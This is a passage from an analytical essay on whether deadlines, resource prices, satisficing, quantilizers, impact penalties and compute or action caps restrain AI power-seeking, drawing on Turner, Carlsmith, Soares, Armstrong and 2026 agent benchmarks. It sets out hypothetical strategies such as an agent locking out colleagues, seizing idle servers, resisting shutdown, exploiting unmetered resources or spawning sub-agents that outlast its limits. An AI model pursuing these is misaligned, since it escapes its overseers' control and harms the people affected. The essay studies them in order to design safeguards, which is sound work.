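Turner and colleagues prove for every value of γ that an agent tends to prefer the choice that leaves it more options, but only if those options include an exact counterpart of everything the other choice offers. They describe this condition as hard to satisfy. Their more widely applicable results are for γ equal to one, where the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player caught by a ghost stays in a single "game over" state, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of others. For most ways of assigning rewards to these states, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid the ghost.

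An agent of this kind is almost the opposite of one with a deadline, because it ignores temporary rewards while the agent with a deadline ignores everything after a certain time. The Pac-Man result therefore gives us little reason to expect a system with a bounded objective to avoid being switched off once its task is over. The results for every γ are more relevant to what the system does before its task ends, but their conditions are much harder to meet.

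Turner and colleagues also show that their measure of power changes smoothly with γ. An action that leads to strictly more power when γ is one therefore still does so when γ is close enough to one. They leave open whether such actions also tend to be optimal when γ is close to one. They conjecture that an agent with γ near one would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad, in the 2026 paper, objects that they offer this conjecture "without extended argument".

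Most of Thorstad's other objections would apply whatever the horizon. One of them, though, is particularly relevant to deadlines. The theorems concern what most ways of rearranging an agent's rewards would favour, and he points out that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. If a company succeeds in giving an agent a score that stops at five o'clock, it doesn't matter that most other scores would have made the agent want to keep running. (It does matter if the company might easily have failed.)

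A discount factor is also a poor substitute for a deadline in the growth model. Suppose the drug company's system has no deadline but discounts future batches. With γ at 0.9 per hour, an extra unit of capacity is worth about 9.5 batches over the whole future, slightly less than the ten needed to make growth worthwhile. With γ at 0.99, the same unit is worth almost 100 batches, so the system should grow. But this stays true however long it has been growing, because it always has as much future ahead of it as before. One more hour of growth always improves the plan, so the system never tests anything, whereas a deadline would force it to stop growing and start testing.

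### Power over outcomes that count

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses no discounting. Its agents make a finite series of choices, with chance events in between, and care only about the final outcome. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose one position over another if the first offers every possibility the second does and some extra ones. If the first position also improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some sacrifice or risk to reach it.

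These proofs all require the agent to have choices left after it gains power, and those choices must affect something it cares about, but none of the proofs requires a long future. If the coding agent gets its new servers at one minute to five, it may have more power by most standards, but it can't use them to change its score.

Tarsney also finds that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing more about its goals. An agent that would be happy with almost any outcome mainly wants the ability to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few good ones. Tarsney expects power to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, but even then the agent may not pursue it if doing so has very large downsides or if it can expect a very good result anyway.

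A deadline makes both exceptions more likely. An agent has less time to gain great power, so trying is harder and more likely to fail, and an agent with an achievable task can already expect to do well. A bounded task also reduces how much power is worth having. If an agent's score depends only on the speed of one web page at five o'clock, complete control of that page and the timer that measures it would be as good as control of the world. That smaller amount of control is far less worrying and much easier to get by the deadline.

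### Time to gain power and time to use it

In the second essay of a series on how to solve the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists a long enough time horizon as one condition for the kind of power-seeking that people worry about. An AI system has to care about consequences far enough ahead to gain power and then use it for its goals. In the acquisition inequality, the system spends c minutes getting the servers and has T − c minutes left to use them. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes. Breaking into other computers might help in principle, but there might not be time. If the break-in took five minutes and doubled the agent's speed, the agent would get exactly as much done as without it.

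Carlsmith thinks the horizon that is short enough to be safe depends on how fast a system can gain power and use it, so he doesn't name one. He expects the most serious forms of power-seeking to need a fair amount of patience. He also sees no strong commercial case for systems that optimize over unlimited time, and thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage a system to acquire resources on a large scale. Some of these tasks, such as looking for hidden weaknesses in code or judging whether another system's proposed action is dangerous, could help keep other AI systems safe. He and Drexler largely agree on this point.

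In Carlsmith's account, a system with a long enough horizon will seek power only if it also prefers its best plan for seizing power to its best alternative, given how likely the plan is to succeed, what the system would have to do along the way and what would happen if the plan failed. He compares this to an employee who would have a 50% chance of success if she tried to steal $10 million from her company. She may well decide against it because she likes her job, dislikes lying or fears prison. A deadline makes power less valuable to an AI system, but these other considerations can stop it from taking resources even when it has time to benefit from them.

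A deadline leaves more time for resources to become useful in the longer tasks that people also want done. Carlsmith's examples are helping a company grow over the next five years and managing a retirement portfolio. Five years is long enough to benefit from almost any resource that takes only months to become worth the effort of acquiring it. An agent running a company also has to acquire customers, money and equipment to do its job. Its employers need it to gain resources in some ways and not in others, and a deadline doesn't block only the unwanted ways.

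## Can a modest task still reward extreme effort?

A task with a fixed target and a deadline can still give an AI system a use for almost unlimited resources. Even if exceeding the target adds nothing to its score, the system can always use more resources to make it a little more likely that it has met the target.

### The broom and the cauldron

The best-known example comes from Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies how to align advanced AI with people's goals. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk at Google, Soares borrows a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Soares imagines that the broom runs a program with this score:

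U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

The program searches through the broom's possible actions, predicts the expected score of each, and picks one with a high expected score. Because the score is either 1 or 0, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full.

Soares finds two faults in this program. First, it leaves out nearly everything else Mickey cares about. It has no penalty of, say, 10 points for a flooded workshop or a million for a death. Second, even with those penalties, the broom could keep raising its expected score through more effort. Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. There might be a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so one more bucket could raise the probability to 99.99%. If fetching the bucket loses no points, the broom should fetch it to improve its expected score. If Mickey penalizes flooding,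 the broom can use its spare resources in other ways, such as adding better sensors or thickening the cauldron.

The score looks modest because it can never exceed one point. If the broom earned a point for every bucket, it would have an obvious reason to overfill the cauldron. Here the goal is open-ended only because the broom maximizes the probability of earning its one point, and that probability can always get closer to 1.

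The same reasoning applies to being switched off. If the broom were stopped at 99.9%, it would lose at most a thousandth of a point. That is a very weak reason to resist, but nothing in this score outweighs it.

A coding agent could be in the same position. Suppose it scores 1 if the checkout page loads in under two seconds at five o'clock and 0 otherwise. By three o'clock the page passes every test. The agent could still rerun the tests on a thousand machines, or take away its colleagues' permission to change the site before five. Locking them out would be power-seeking, and the agent would gain from it even though its task was small and nearly finished.

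### Counting paperclips

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes a version of the problem in which the system only has to make a fixed number of things. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. When the tenth seems to be finished, the agent still gains more from checking the count again than from stopping. Bostrom calls the possible result infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal at our expense.

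Counting doesn't change the number of paperclips, so it raises the expected score only if the system can correct any mistake it finds. A deadline therefore solves part of the problem. If only paperclips made by five o'clock count, the system has no use for counting equipment after five. An instruction to make them "as soon as possible" doesn't have this effect, because the system could make ten paperclips quickly and then check them forever. Even with the deadline, extra cameras and computers could improve its chances before five.

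### MIRI's definition of a task

Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, defines a task more strictly than most people would, as a goal "bounded in space, time, fulfillability, and effort required to fulfill". *Task goal*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the same idea, works through the cauldron example with a deadline of 1 p.m. The broom's goal then has three of the four bounds:

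- It concerns a small region of space, since only one cauldron matters.
- It concerns a limited time, since the broom has to finish by one o'clock.
- The broom can completely fulfil it, since no outcome is better than a full cauldron.

The goal still doesn't limit effort. A careful reasoner never assigns probability 1 to a claim about the world, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. So for any plan the broom considers, there can be another that takes more effort and is slightly more likely to succeed. Ending this series of plans requires a limit on how much effort is worthwhile, because the first three bounds don't end it.

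Soares also wants the limit to apply inside the system, with "nothing open-ended anywhere". A broom with a bounded task could still contain a subprocess that tries to reduce memory use as far as possible, and that subprocess would always have a use for better ways to do it.

Drexler's conditions are close to MIRI's, although the two started from opposite expectations about advanced AI. Drexler bounds effort by putting a cost on resource use, so a service with a deadline and a fixed target but no cost for using resources would meet neither set of conditions.

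### How a price stops the effort

Suppose a task is worth 100 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With no effort it is certain to fail. Each unit of effort costs one point and halves the chance of failure, so an agent that uses n units has an expected score of

100 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) − n

The nth unit adds 100/2ⁿ points before its cost. The agent should keep going as long as this is more than one.

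| Units of effort | Chance of failure | Points added by the last unit, before its cost | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 49 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5 | 84.5 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.1 | 91.9 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 92.4 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.8 | 92.2 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 89.9 |

The sixth unit adds about 1.6 points, which is more than the one-point penalty for using it. The seventh would add only about 0.8, so the agent stops at six and accepts a failure rate of about 1.6%, although it could easily do better.

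The penalty works so well here partly because the task is modest. Once the chance of failure is 1.6%, no further action can add more than 1.6 points to the agent's score. Taking over the company's whole data centre is worthwhile only if the penalty for doing so is less than that, however much computing power the data centre contains. An agent that earns points for every extra unit of output has no such limit on what it can gain. A fixed target doesn't prevent extreme effort by itself, but it allows a small penalty to do so.

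The price of resources has to suit the task. If each unit halves the chance of failure, an agent would use only 26 units even if success were worth 100 million points instead of 100. But if n units leave a failure chance of 1/(n + 1), extra effort helps more slowly, and the agent would stop at 9 units for the 100-point task and 9,999 for the 100-million-point one. A company that gives its agents larger rewards for important work, without raising the price of resources, may loosen the limit far more than it expects.

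### When one resource is free

Now suppose the designers forgot to penalize the use of one resource, such as time on a shared testing cluster, and that each unit of it also halves the chance of failure. If the agent has already used six penalized units, the first unpenalized one adds about 0.8 points, the next about 0.4 and the next about 0.2. These gains soon become tiny, but they never reach zero and no penalty offsets them, so using more of the cluster always raises the score. A deadline limits how many hours the agent can use the cluster, but not how many machines it should use at once.

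With unlimited free units, the agent would also stop using paid ones. After seven free units, a paid unit would add only about 0.4 points, less than it costs. The company's records would then show no use of paid resources, even though the agent was taking as much of the cluster as it could get.

Even a very small penalty for using the cluster would change this. If each unit on the cluster deducted a hundredth of a point, the agent would stop after 13 units. The designers need to remember to include a penalty, but they can set it without knowing exactly what the cluster is worth.

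Drexler's reply to the cauldron problem is therefore right for everything the score puts a price on. The broom stops fetching water if buckets cost something, and the coding agent stops testing if machines do. But charging for machine-hours does nothing to discourage the agent from locking out its colleagues, which takes almost no computing. Drexler's further condition, a cost on effects outside the task, would discourage it if the designers managed to measure that effect. (Which resources real systems leave unmetered is a separate matter.)

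Other proposals try to limit effort without setting a penalty for every resource. Some change how the system chooses among plans, and others penalize a plan's consequences instead of the resources it uses.

### Satisficing

A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. *Task goal* suggests telling the broom to make the cauldron at least 90% full with at least 95% probability. Once the broom has a plan that meets this standard, no other plan counts as better, so it has no reason to keep improving the plan.

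This solves the original problem but doesn't require the broom to choose a modest plan. *Soft optimizer*, a related entry, points out that a plan with a 99.999999% chance of success also passes a 95% threshold. In the example with halving failure rates, five units of effort are enough to pass, but so are fifty or five million, and the rule doesn't favour any of these. The designers could also require the system to choose the passing plan that takes the least effort. It would then stop at five units, but they would again have to decide what counts as effort, and the new rule would fail to limit the use of a free resource, just as the price did.

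Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer able to modify itself might not remain one. A maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected score, so its expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's. If the satisficer is below its target and working out a good plan is complicated, rewriting itself as a maximizer may be the easiest way to reach the target.

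A commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips. On a game show, she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse to get ten instead. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer, she would refuse the nine and get ten, which would raise her expected total to nine. Sally therefore has a reason to rewrite herself as a maximizer before the toss.

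Other commenters objected that Sally could choose a whole strategy at the start, including refusing the nine, without rewriting herself. They also pointed out that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change. These are good objections, and they make the title of Armstrong's post too strong. *Mild optimization*, an article in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, makes the more defensible claim that a satisficer may find building a maximizer just as acceptable as building another satisficer. The danger is that its own restraint may not carry over to the programs it writes or the systems it hands work to.

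*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a later variation in which an agent aims to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. An agent told to aim for 95% would have no reason to prefer 99.99%. But it could still use extreme means to reach 95% unless another part of its design prevented that.

### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes a design called a quantilizer, proposed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The designers start with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 1% when q is 0.01, keeping the actions' relative probabilities.

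This limits how often the quantilizer does anything strange. Suppose that one person in a million, asked to speed up the checkout page, would take over another team's servers. Even if that is the most effective action, it makes up only one ten-thousandth of the top 1%, so the quantilizer would do it once in 10,000 attempts, while a maximizer would do it every time. In general, no action is more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. Taylor shows that the expected harm from using the quantilizer is likewise at most 1/q times that from using the base distribution, including harm that the designers left out of the score.

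Quantilizers also address Armstrong's objection. Building a maximizer may be a good way for a satisficer to reach its target, but a quantilizer will rarely build one if people rarely respond to requests that way. A quantilizer doesn't need a penalty for using each resource either, since people filling cauldrons hardly ever use a thousand buckets.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey explains that it assumes people may forget to mention some failures when they write down a goal, but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. If ordinary people often cause a certain kind of harm and the score ignores it, a quantilizer may cause up to 1/q times as much.

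Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make repeated decisions. If taking over the servers requires three choices, and the agent quantilizes each one with q at 0.01, each step can become 100 times as likely and the whole sequence a million times as likely. A quantilizer is therefore better suited to choosing a single plan than to working for hours as an agent.

The limit applies to good actions too. If only one person in a billion would think of a cure for some disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it at most once in ten million attempts. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something engineers could build.

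### Reduced impact

Another approach is to penalize a system for changing the world, whatever resources it uses. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the system the score

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R measures the system's impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They want u to have an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, while R can grow without limit. The system then can't make up for an enormous impact by doing its task extremely well. Drexler cites this work as an example of how a score could discourage unwanted effects.

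Suppose the broom can choose between a careful plan, with a 99.9% chance of success and an impact of 1, and flooding the workshop, with a 99.99% chance of success and an impact of 100. The careful plan is best for any μ between about 0.00001 and 1. If μ is higher, the broom does nothing, and if it is lower, the broom floods the workshop. The penalty covers effects on buckets, servers and locked-out colleagues, as long as R measures those effects.

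The range of safe values isn't always so wide. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest starting with a very large μ and reducing it until the system does something useful, but they warn that a single step could take the system from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe value at all. If people heard that an AI had done something, they might talk about it and change their plans, so any action would have a large impact. If both of the broom's plans therefore had an impact of 100, the flood would be the better choice whenever the broom acted at all, because the flood is slightly more likely to succeed.

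Measuring R is also difficult, because everything a system does changes the world in some way. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the future if the system is switched on with the future if a chance event stops it from ever starting. One of their proposals describes each future by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. It then penalizes the system for changing the probabilities of different combinations of these facts. They hope that no system could gain great power without disturbing some of them. Drexler's proposed models of human approval could help identify which effects people consider significant. Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed work on the problem in *Low-impact agency* and still found a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

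Another difficulty is that people often want an AI system to have a large effect. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine using a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, which a low-impact system would refuse to do. Their solution uses two systems, each of which calculates one coordinate of the laser's aim and cares only about the case in which the other is switched off. In that case the laser would miss anyway, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. With both coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid. This fails if the systems are robots that can look around, because each would have to act as if the other were switched off while watching it work.

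## What does a limit count: seconds, steps, compute or actions?

A rule that caps or penalizes an AI system's effort can count wall-clock time, serial steps, total compute or actions. Wall-clock time is the time from the start of a task to its end. Serial steps are operations that must run one after another because each depends on the result of the one before. Total compute is all the calculation used for a task, across all machines, though for language models people often count tokens instead. Actions are things the system does outside its own reasoning, such as running a command or sending a message.

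| What the limit counts | What it restrains | What it leaves free | Risk it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Plans that have to wait for events or slow results | How many copies work at once, and how fast | Long plans |
| Serial steps | Chains of reasoning in which each step builds on the last | How many chains run side by side | Deep reasoning |
| Total compute or tokens | How many possibilities a system can examine | How long it takes, and what it does with the answer | Broad search |
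| Actions | How often a system affects the outside world | How long it thinks first, and how much each action sets off | Outside effects |

A five o'clock deadline for the checkout page therefore tells us little about how much the coding agent can think or do before five.

### From an hour to 18 million tokens

Suppose a language model writes 50 tokens a second, or 180,000 in an hour. It chooses each token after reading the ones before it, so the longest chain of reasoning it can complete in that time is 180,000 tokens. A hundred copies working in parallel write 18 million tokens in the same hour, but the longest possible chain is still 180,000. This is true even if the copies exchange messages and continue each other's chains, because each token in a chain can be written only after the previous one.

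| Arrangement | Hours | Total tokens | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, 50 tokens a second | 1 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| 100 copies, 50 tokens a second each | 1 | 18 million | 180,000 |
| One copy, 50 tokens a second | 100 | 18 million | 18 million |
| One copy, 500 tokens a second | 1 | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |

A one-hour cap rules out only the third arrangement, while a cap of 18 million tokens allows all four. The last row shows that faster hardware lets a service do more within the same time limit.

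Extra copies help with some problems much more than others. A hundred copies can try a hundred ways to speed up a page, or look for a weak password on a hundred servers. They are much less useful for a plan where each move depends on the result of the last.

Most large tasks include some work that can be divided among agents and some that can't. Suppose a task would take one agent ten hours, and nine of those hours can be split evenly among agents but one can't be split at all. With n agents, the task takes 1 + 9/n hours. Nine agents finish in two hours and ninety in 1.1 hours, but no number of agents can finish in less than one. A two-hour cap therefore stops a single agent from completing the task but not a group of nine, while a 50-minute cap stops both.

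### What parallel agents use

Several coding products now let a main agent act as an orchestrator, dividing a large task and assigning the parts to sub-agents. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three such products on 354 tasks, once with sub-agents and once without. The runs with sub-agents took longer on average and used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens, depending on the product. In the 366 cases where a product succeeded both ways, sub-agents shortened the run in 102, and by at least a fifth in 46 of those.

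Time and token use diverged most on the longest tasks. With sub-agents, OpenAI's Codex took an average of 18.8 minutes on these tasks, compared with 17.7 without them, but used about 52 million tokens instead of 11 million. It also passed 58 per cent of the tests instead of 52.

Working in parallel saved little time because of overhead, as Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *SquidAgent*. An agent working alone needs the sum of the times for all the parts, while a group needs the time of its slowest member, plus time to rediscover things the main agent already knew and to reconcile the members' results. Suppose four parts take 10, 15, 15 and 20 minutes. One agent would need an hour, while four would need 20 minutes without overhead, or 50 if the overhead came to half an hour.

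Lin and colleagues reduced both overheads by letting each sub-agent inherit the main agent's conversation and by setting shared conventions in advance. Their system works in parallel only when it expects a clear saving. On nine writing, planning and programming tasks, it finished 2.6 times faster on average than Anthropic's Claude Code. Better coordination, like faster hardware, can therefore let a system do more within the same time limit.

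A limit on total spending can leave an agent with little use for copies of itself. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports that sub-agents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points on randomly chosen tasks, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well. An agent with only a deadline would still have gained from copies of itself on those tasks.

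Broad search helps much more on some problems. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, had AI agents search for materials models in which a fragile quantum state would be more robust. In the first two hours, a group of 18 agents that shared a message board tried 38 distinct search strategies, while two isolated agents tried 6 between them. The strongest groups improved one of the starting models by a factor of 10.8, while the six isolated agents that worked on it improved it by factors of 1.1 to 3.2. Each agent in a group used fewer tokens than an isolated agent. A per-agent token cap would therefore have stopped the isolated agents first, so a limit meant to restrain broad search has to cover the whole group.

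Copies are also quick to obtain. In one run that Li and colleagues describe, 20 sub-agents started within 11 seconds. A copy that takes seconds to start can bring a net benefit within minutes, so it may be useful even under a short deadline. Starting sub-agents is not power-seeking when the people who set the task allow it. But an agent that has reached its permitted number, and is otherwise limited only by a deadline, may still do better by starting more.

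### Metered and unmetered resources

A resource is metered if its use counts against the budget, and unmetered otherwise. Researchers who test AI agents have to specify exactly what they count, and their rules show how much a limit on a single resource can leave uncounted.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on controlling a simulated two-armed robot. In one task, hitting a block with a hammer, an agent may make up to 42 tool calls. It can give the robot one command per call, or it can write a program containing many commands and submit it as a single call. With a hundred commands in each program, 42 calls would allow 4,200 commands. The benchmark therefore also limits the task to 60 simulated seconds of physical execution, including commands run inside programs. The time an agent spends thinking doesn't count toward either limit.

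A time limit may not count all the time that passes. *SCIEXAM FOR ENSO* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve AI systems six hours each to build a model of the El Niño climate cycle. The clock stops when the company that supplies the AI model has a brief failure, or when a system has used up its quota and must wait for a stated reset time. These pauses can total at most six hours, and no run can last longer than 18 hours of real time. This is fair to the systems, which shouldn't lose working time to somebody else's outage. But if a system had left a simulation running when a pause began, the simulation would continue for time that didn't count toward the limit, unless the testers paused it too.

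The systems also did very different amounts of computation in the same six hours. GPT-6 Astra read 42.7 million tokens over 432 model calls, while Gemini 3.8 Flash read 487.3 million over 3,429 calls. Most of this was text the systems had already read in earlier calls. Gemini read more than eleven times as many tokens, but its climate model scored lower.

In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) limited far more in their robotics tests: time, tokens, processors, memory, disk space and, in some tasks, the number of steps the robot could take. They set the token limit so high that no attempt reached it.

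They also compared a simulated world that pauses while the agent thinks with one that keeps moving. On 54 tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 23 times when the world paused and 17 times when it didn't. For Claude Opus 5.5, the counts were 10 and 4. Most real settings don't pause while an agent thinks, but for a system that is fast enough compared with the humans it faces, the effect would be nearly the same as if they did.

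A limit on real actions also doesn't restrict practice. In one version of these tests, the agent could restart the simulation as often as it liked and read the exact position of every object before submitting its answer. GPT-6 Astra solved 77 per cent of the tasks this way, and 30 per cent when it had to rely on the robot's sensors, usually without restarts. Better information explains part of the difference, but Wang and colleagues found that restarts helped GPT-6 Astra more than exact positions did. An agent that can practise privately may need only a few real actions to do something complicated.

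### Why several limits restrain more than one

When a limit covers only one resource, a system can often improve its score by using more of the others. If the coding agent has only a deadline, it can benefit from more copies of itself. If it has only a token allowance, it can benefit from more time, because it can start slow programs and wait for them. If its colleagues cap only the number of commands, it has a reason to think longer and put more into each command.

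Suppose the company gives the coding agent one hour and half a million tokens, and counts the tokens of every sub-agent. If each copy uses 50 tokens a second, the agent could run a hundred copies for 100 seconds each or two copies for the full hour. With only the time limit, it could run a hundred copies for the full hour and use 18 million tokens.

But tokens measure only the language model's work. A command of 30 tokens could start an ordinary program on a thousand processors and run it for ten minutes, using about 167 processor-hours. Agents do take such opportunities. In a simulated soccer task, Wang and colleagues gave agents a graphics processor and software for training neural networks. The agents used them to train a separate program to control the robot, and only programs trained this way won. The company therefore needs to meter processor time as well as tokens.

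A limit on actions needs similar care, because one action can start many others. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a design in which a main agent writes one script that starts all its sub-agents at once. Each added sub-agent raises the cost, but the delay depends on the slowest one. If the company counts the script as one action, the agent could start two sub-agents or two hundred without using more of its allowance. The company could prevent this by counting every command that each sub-agent runs.

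A supervisor who records several quantities can also see how far they diverge. *SwarmBench* (2026) divides the combined duration of all model and tool calls by the elapsed time. A ratio of 5 after a one-hour run means the system did about five hours of operations. The ratio shows that an hour was a poor measure of how much work the system did, though not whether that work was useful.

Even a full set of limits on quantity barely restricts what each action can do. An agent with a single command left could still delete a customer database. Limits on time and compute make it harder for an agent to find and carry out an elaborate plan, but they do not replace restrictions on which systems it may change.

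### Caps and budgets

A cap halts a run when some count reaches a threshold, while a budget, as used here, is an amount the system takes into account when deciding what to do. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) makes this distinction by comparing ordinary programs with AI agents. An operating system can kill a program that uses too much memory, whatever the program was for. An agent that takes its budget into account could choose a simpler method as the money runs low, accept a rougher result, or ask for more.

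Foster's main complaint is that caps often act too late. By the time an agent reaches its spending limit, it may already have wasted most of the money or done something irreversible. He wants systems that predict what a step will use and intervene before the agent takes it.

A time cap can stop an agent on schedule, but the agent still has to plan its work to fit the time if it is to produce a good program. In a run described by Li and colleagues, Kimi Code, a Chinese coding agent, had 40 minutes to rebuild a program that processes biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, its main agent handed most of the work to 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish, assuming they could take up to two hours. The cap ended the run before the main agent had combined or tested anything, and the resulting program passed 92 of 440 tests.

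*Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (2026) gives another example of how the choice of plan matters, comparing groups of coding agents that follow different spending strategies. One group used as many parallel workers as possible and delivered quickly, but spent much of its budget on messages between them. Another worked cautiously in sequence to save tokens, and a third moved between the two approaches depending on how much budget was left.

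The unit also matters because a system can only plan with a quantity it can predict. Lin and colleagues asked a language model to estimate how many tokens each of 59 subtasks would need and how long each would take. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the subtasks, its token estimates scored 0.77 and its time estimates only 0.16. Lin and colleagues suggest that models judge time by how long the work would take a human engineer. An agent may therefore keep to a limit of 100,000 tokens much more easily than to a limit of half an hour.

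For safety, the main weakness of a budget is that it relies on the system to respect it. The agents that Lamb and colleagues tested often failed to respect their budgets when their scores didn't depend on it. A cap works without the system's cooperation, provided the system can't tamper with it. Foster's suggestion that agents negotiate for more resources is safe only if a person can refuse and the agent can't take the resources anyway.

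The two can work together. The company could tell the coding agent to finish within 50 minutes, have a separate program stop it after 60, and keep the timer where the agent can't change it. The agent would then have ten spare minutes to save its work, and a mistake in its planning couldn't extend the run past 60 minutes.

### Effects that outlast the task

Suppose the coding agent schedules a job that clears the checkout page's stored data every hour. Setting this up takes one command, a few dozen tokens and less than a second. If nobody removes the job, it will run 8,760 times in the next year. A limit on the agent's time, tokens or actions counts the command that created the job, but not the later runs.

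The job could also start another agent. Foster notes that an agent can create child agents that outlive it, each with its own goals and memory of what it has done. If each child starts with a fresh allowance, a strict limit on the parent does little to limit the job as a whole. The simplest fix is to make the children share what remains of the parent's budget and stop at the parent's deadline.

Stopping a process doesn't undo what it has already done. When the 40-minute cap ended Kimi Code's run, it cut off 18 sub-agents, but five had already written files to the shared workspace, and those files stayed. The files were part of what the user had asked for, but a new password or a changed permission would have stayed too.

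Lasting effects therefore need their own limit, on what may remain or keep running after the deadline. That limit can't be zero, because the faster checkout page the company wants is itself a lasting effect. The company could instead list what the agent may leave behind, give the agent passwords that expire at five o'clock, and run everything else on a temporary machine that it deletes afterwards. None of these measures can undo a sent email or a transfer of money, so actions like these have to be checked before the agent takes them.

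Agents don't always know what they have done. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen openly available models office, shopping and programming tasks in which the reply to an important operation didn't make clear whether it had worked. The operation had worked in only some of these cases. In 235 of the 310 attempts with an unclear reply, the agent neither successfully checked the result nor successfully retried a related operation. An agent that is unsure whether it placed an order or created an account can't give a reliable list of what it left behind, so the company would have to get that list from its own servers and accounts.

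## How much planning does it take to find a power-seeking strategy?

An AI system needs computation to come up with a plan to gain power, so Drexler's argument about limited resources applies to planning as well as action. Many people worry that a powerful optimizer with a badly defined goal will find what he calls "perverse plans", which work in unexpected ways and have surprising side effects. He replies that if developers optimize a service to save computation, finding such a plan may take too much computation or require knowledge that the developers left out to save resources.

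Limited planning has an advantage over a penalty on side effects, which covers only the effects that somebody thought to measure. A service that plans little beyond its task may also miss harmful plans that nobody has imagined. The amount of protection depends on how many plans the service considers and what share of them are harmful.

### Sampling plans

Suppose a fraction p of the plans a system considers would both gain it power and help with its task, and its budget allows it to consider n plans. If each plan is an independent draw, the chance that it finds at least one power-seeking plan is

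1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of plans that are power-seeking (p) | 10 plans | 1,000 plans | 100,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| One in 100 | 9.6% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |

If one in a million plans is power-seeking, a system that considers 1,000 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, and halving the budget halves that chance. If 1% of plans are power-seeking, the system is almost certain to find one, and a budget of 500 plans still leaves a chance of more than 99%. Tight budgets are therefore most useful when power-seeking plans are already rare.

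Even rare plans turn up if there are enough tasks. At p of one in a million and 1,000 plans per task, a million separate tasks would produce about a thousand finds. A popular service could reach that number of tasks quickly, and if its copies share notes, one find could be enough for all of them. (Training can also store the results of earlier searches, so that a system doesn't have to repeat them.)

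We can use the same numbers to calculate when it is worth looking for such a plan. The coding agent loses five points for each machine-hour, so if it needs ten seconds on one machine to think of a plan and assess it, each plan lowers its score by about 0.014 points. Suppose that taking another team's servers would add 50 points. When p is one in a million, the chance of finding that strategy adds only 0.00005 expected points per plan, so searching only for such a plan would lower the agent's expected score. The search becomes worthwhile when p is above about one in 3,600. But the agent also considers plans for ordinary reasons, and it might notice the other team's idle servers while looking for a faster way to run its tests.

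Elaborate plans should be rarer than simple ones. If a plan requires six choices and the agent has a one in ten chance of guessing each correctly, its chance of guessing the whole plan is one in a million. With only two choices, the chance is 1%. Limits on time and compute are therefore a much better defence against a long scheme to take over a company than against a simple plan to borrow a server.

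Assuming independent guesses may also overstate how hard a long scheme is to find. If the agent can tell after each choice whether it was right, it needs about ten guesses per choice, or 60 in total, instead of about a million. Often it can get this feedback only by acting, for instance by trying a password, so limits on its actions would restrict the search too. As another check, Drexler suggests watching what a system looks up while it works. A system that organizes food production has good reason to consult services for cooking and delivery, but a request about making neurotoxins should set off a warning.

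### What makes these plans common or rare

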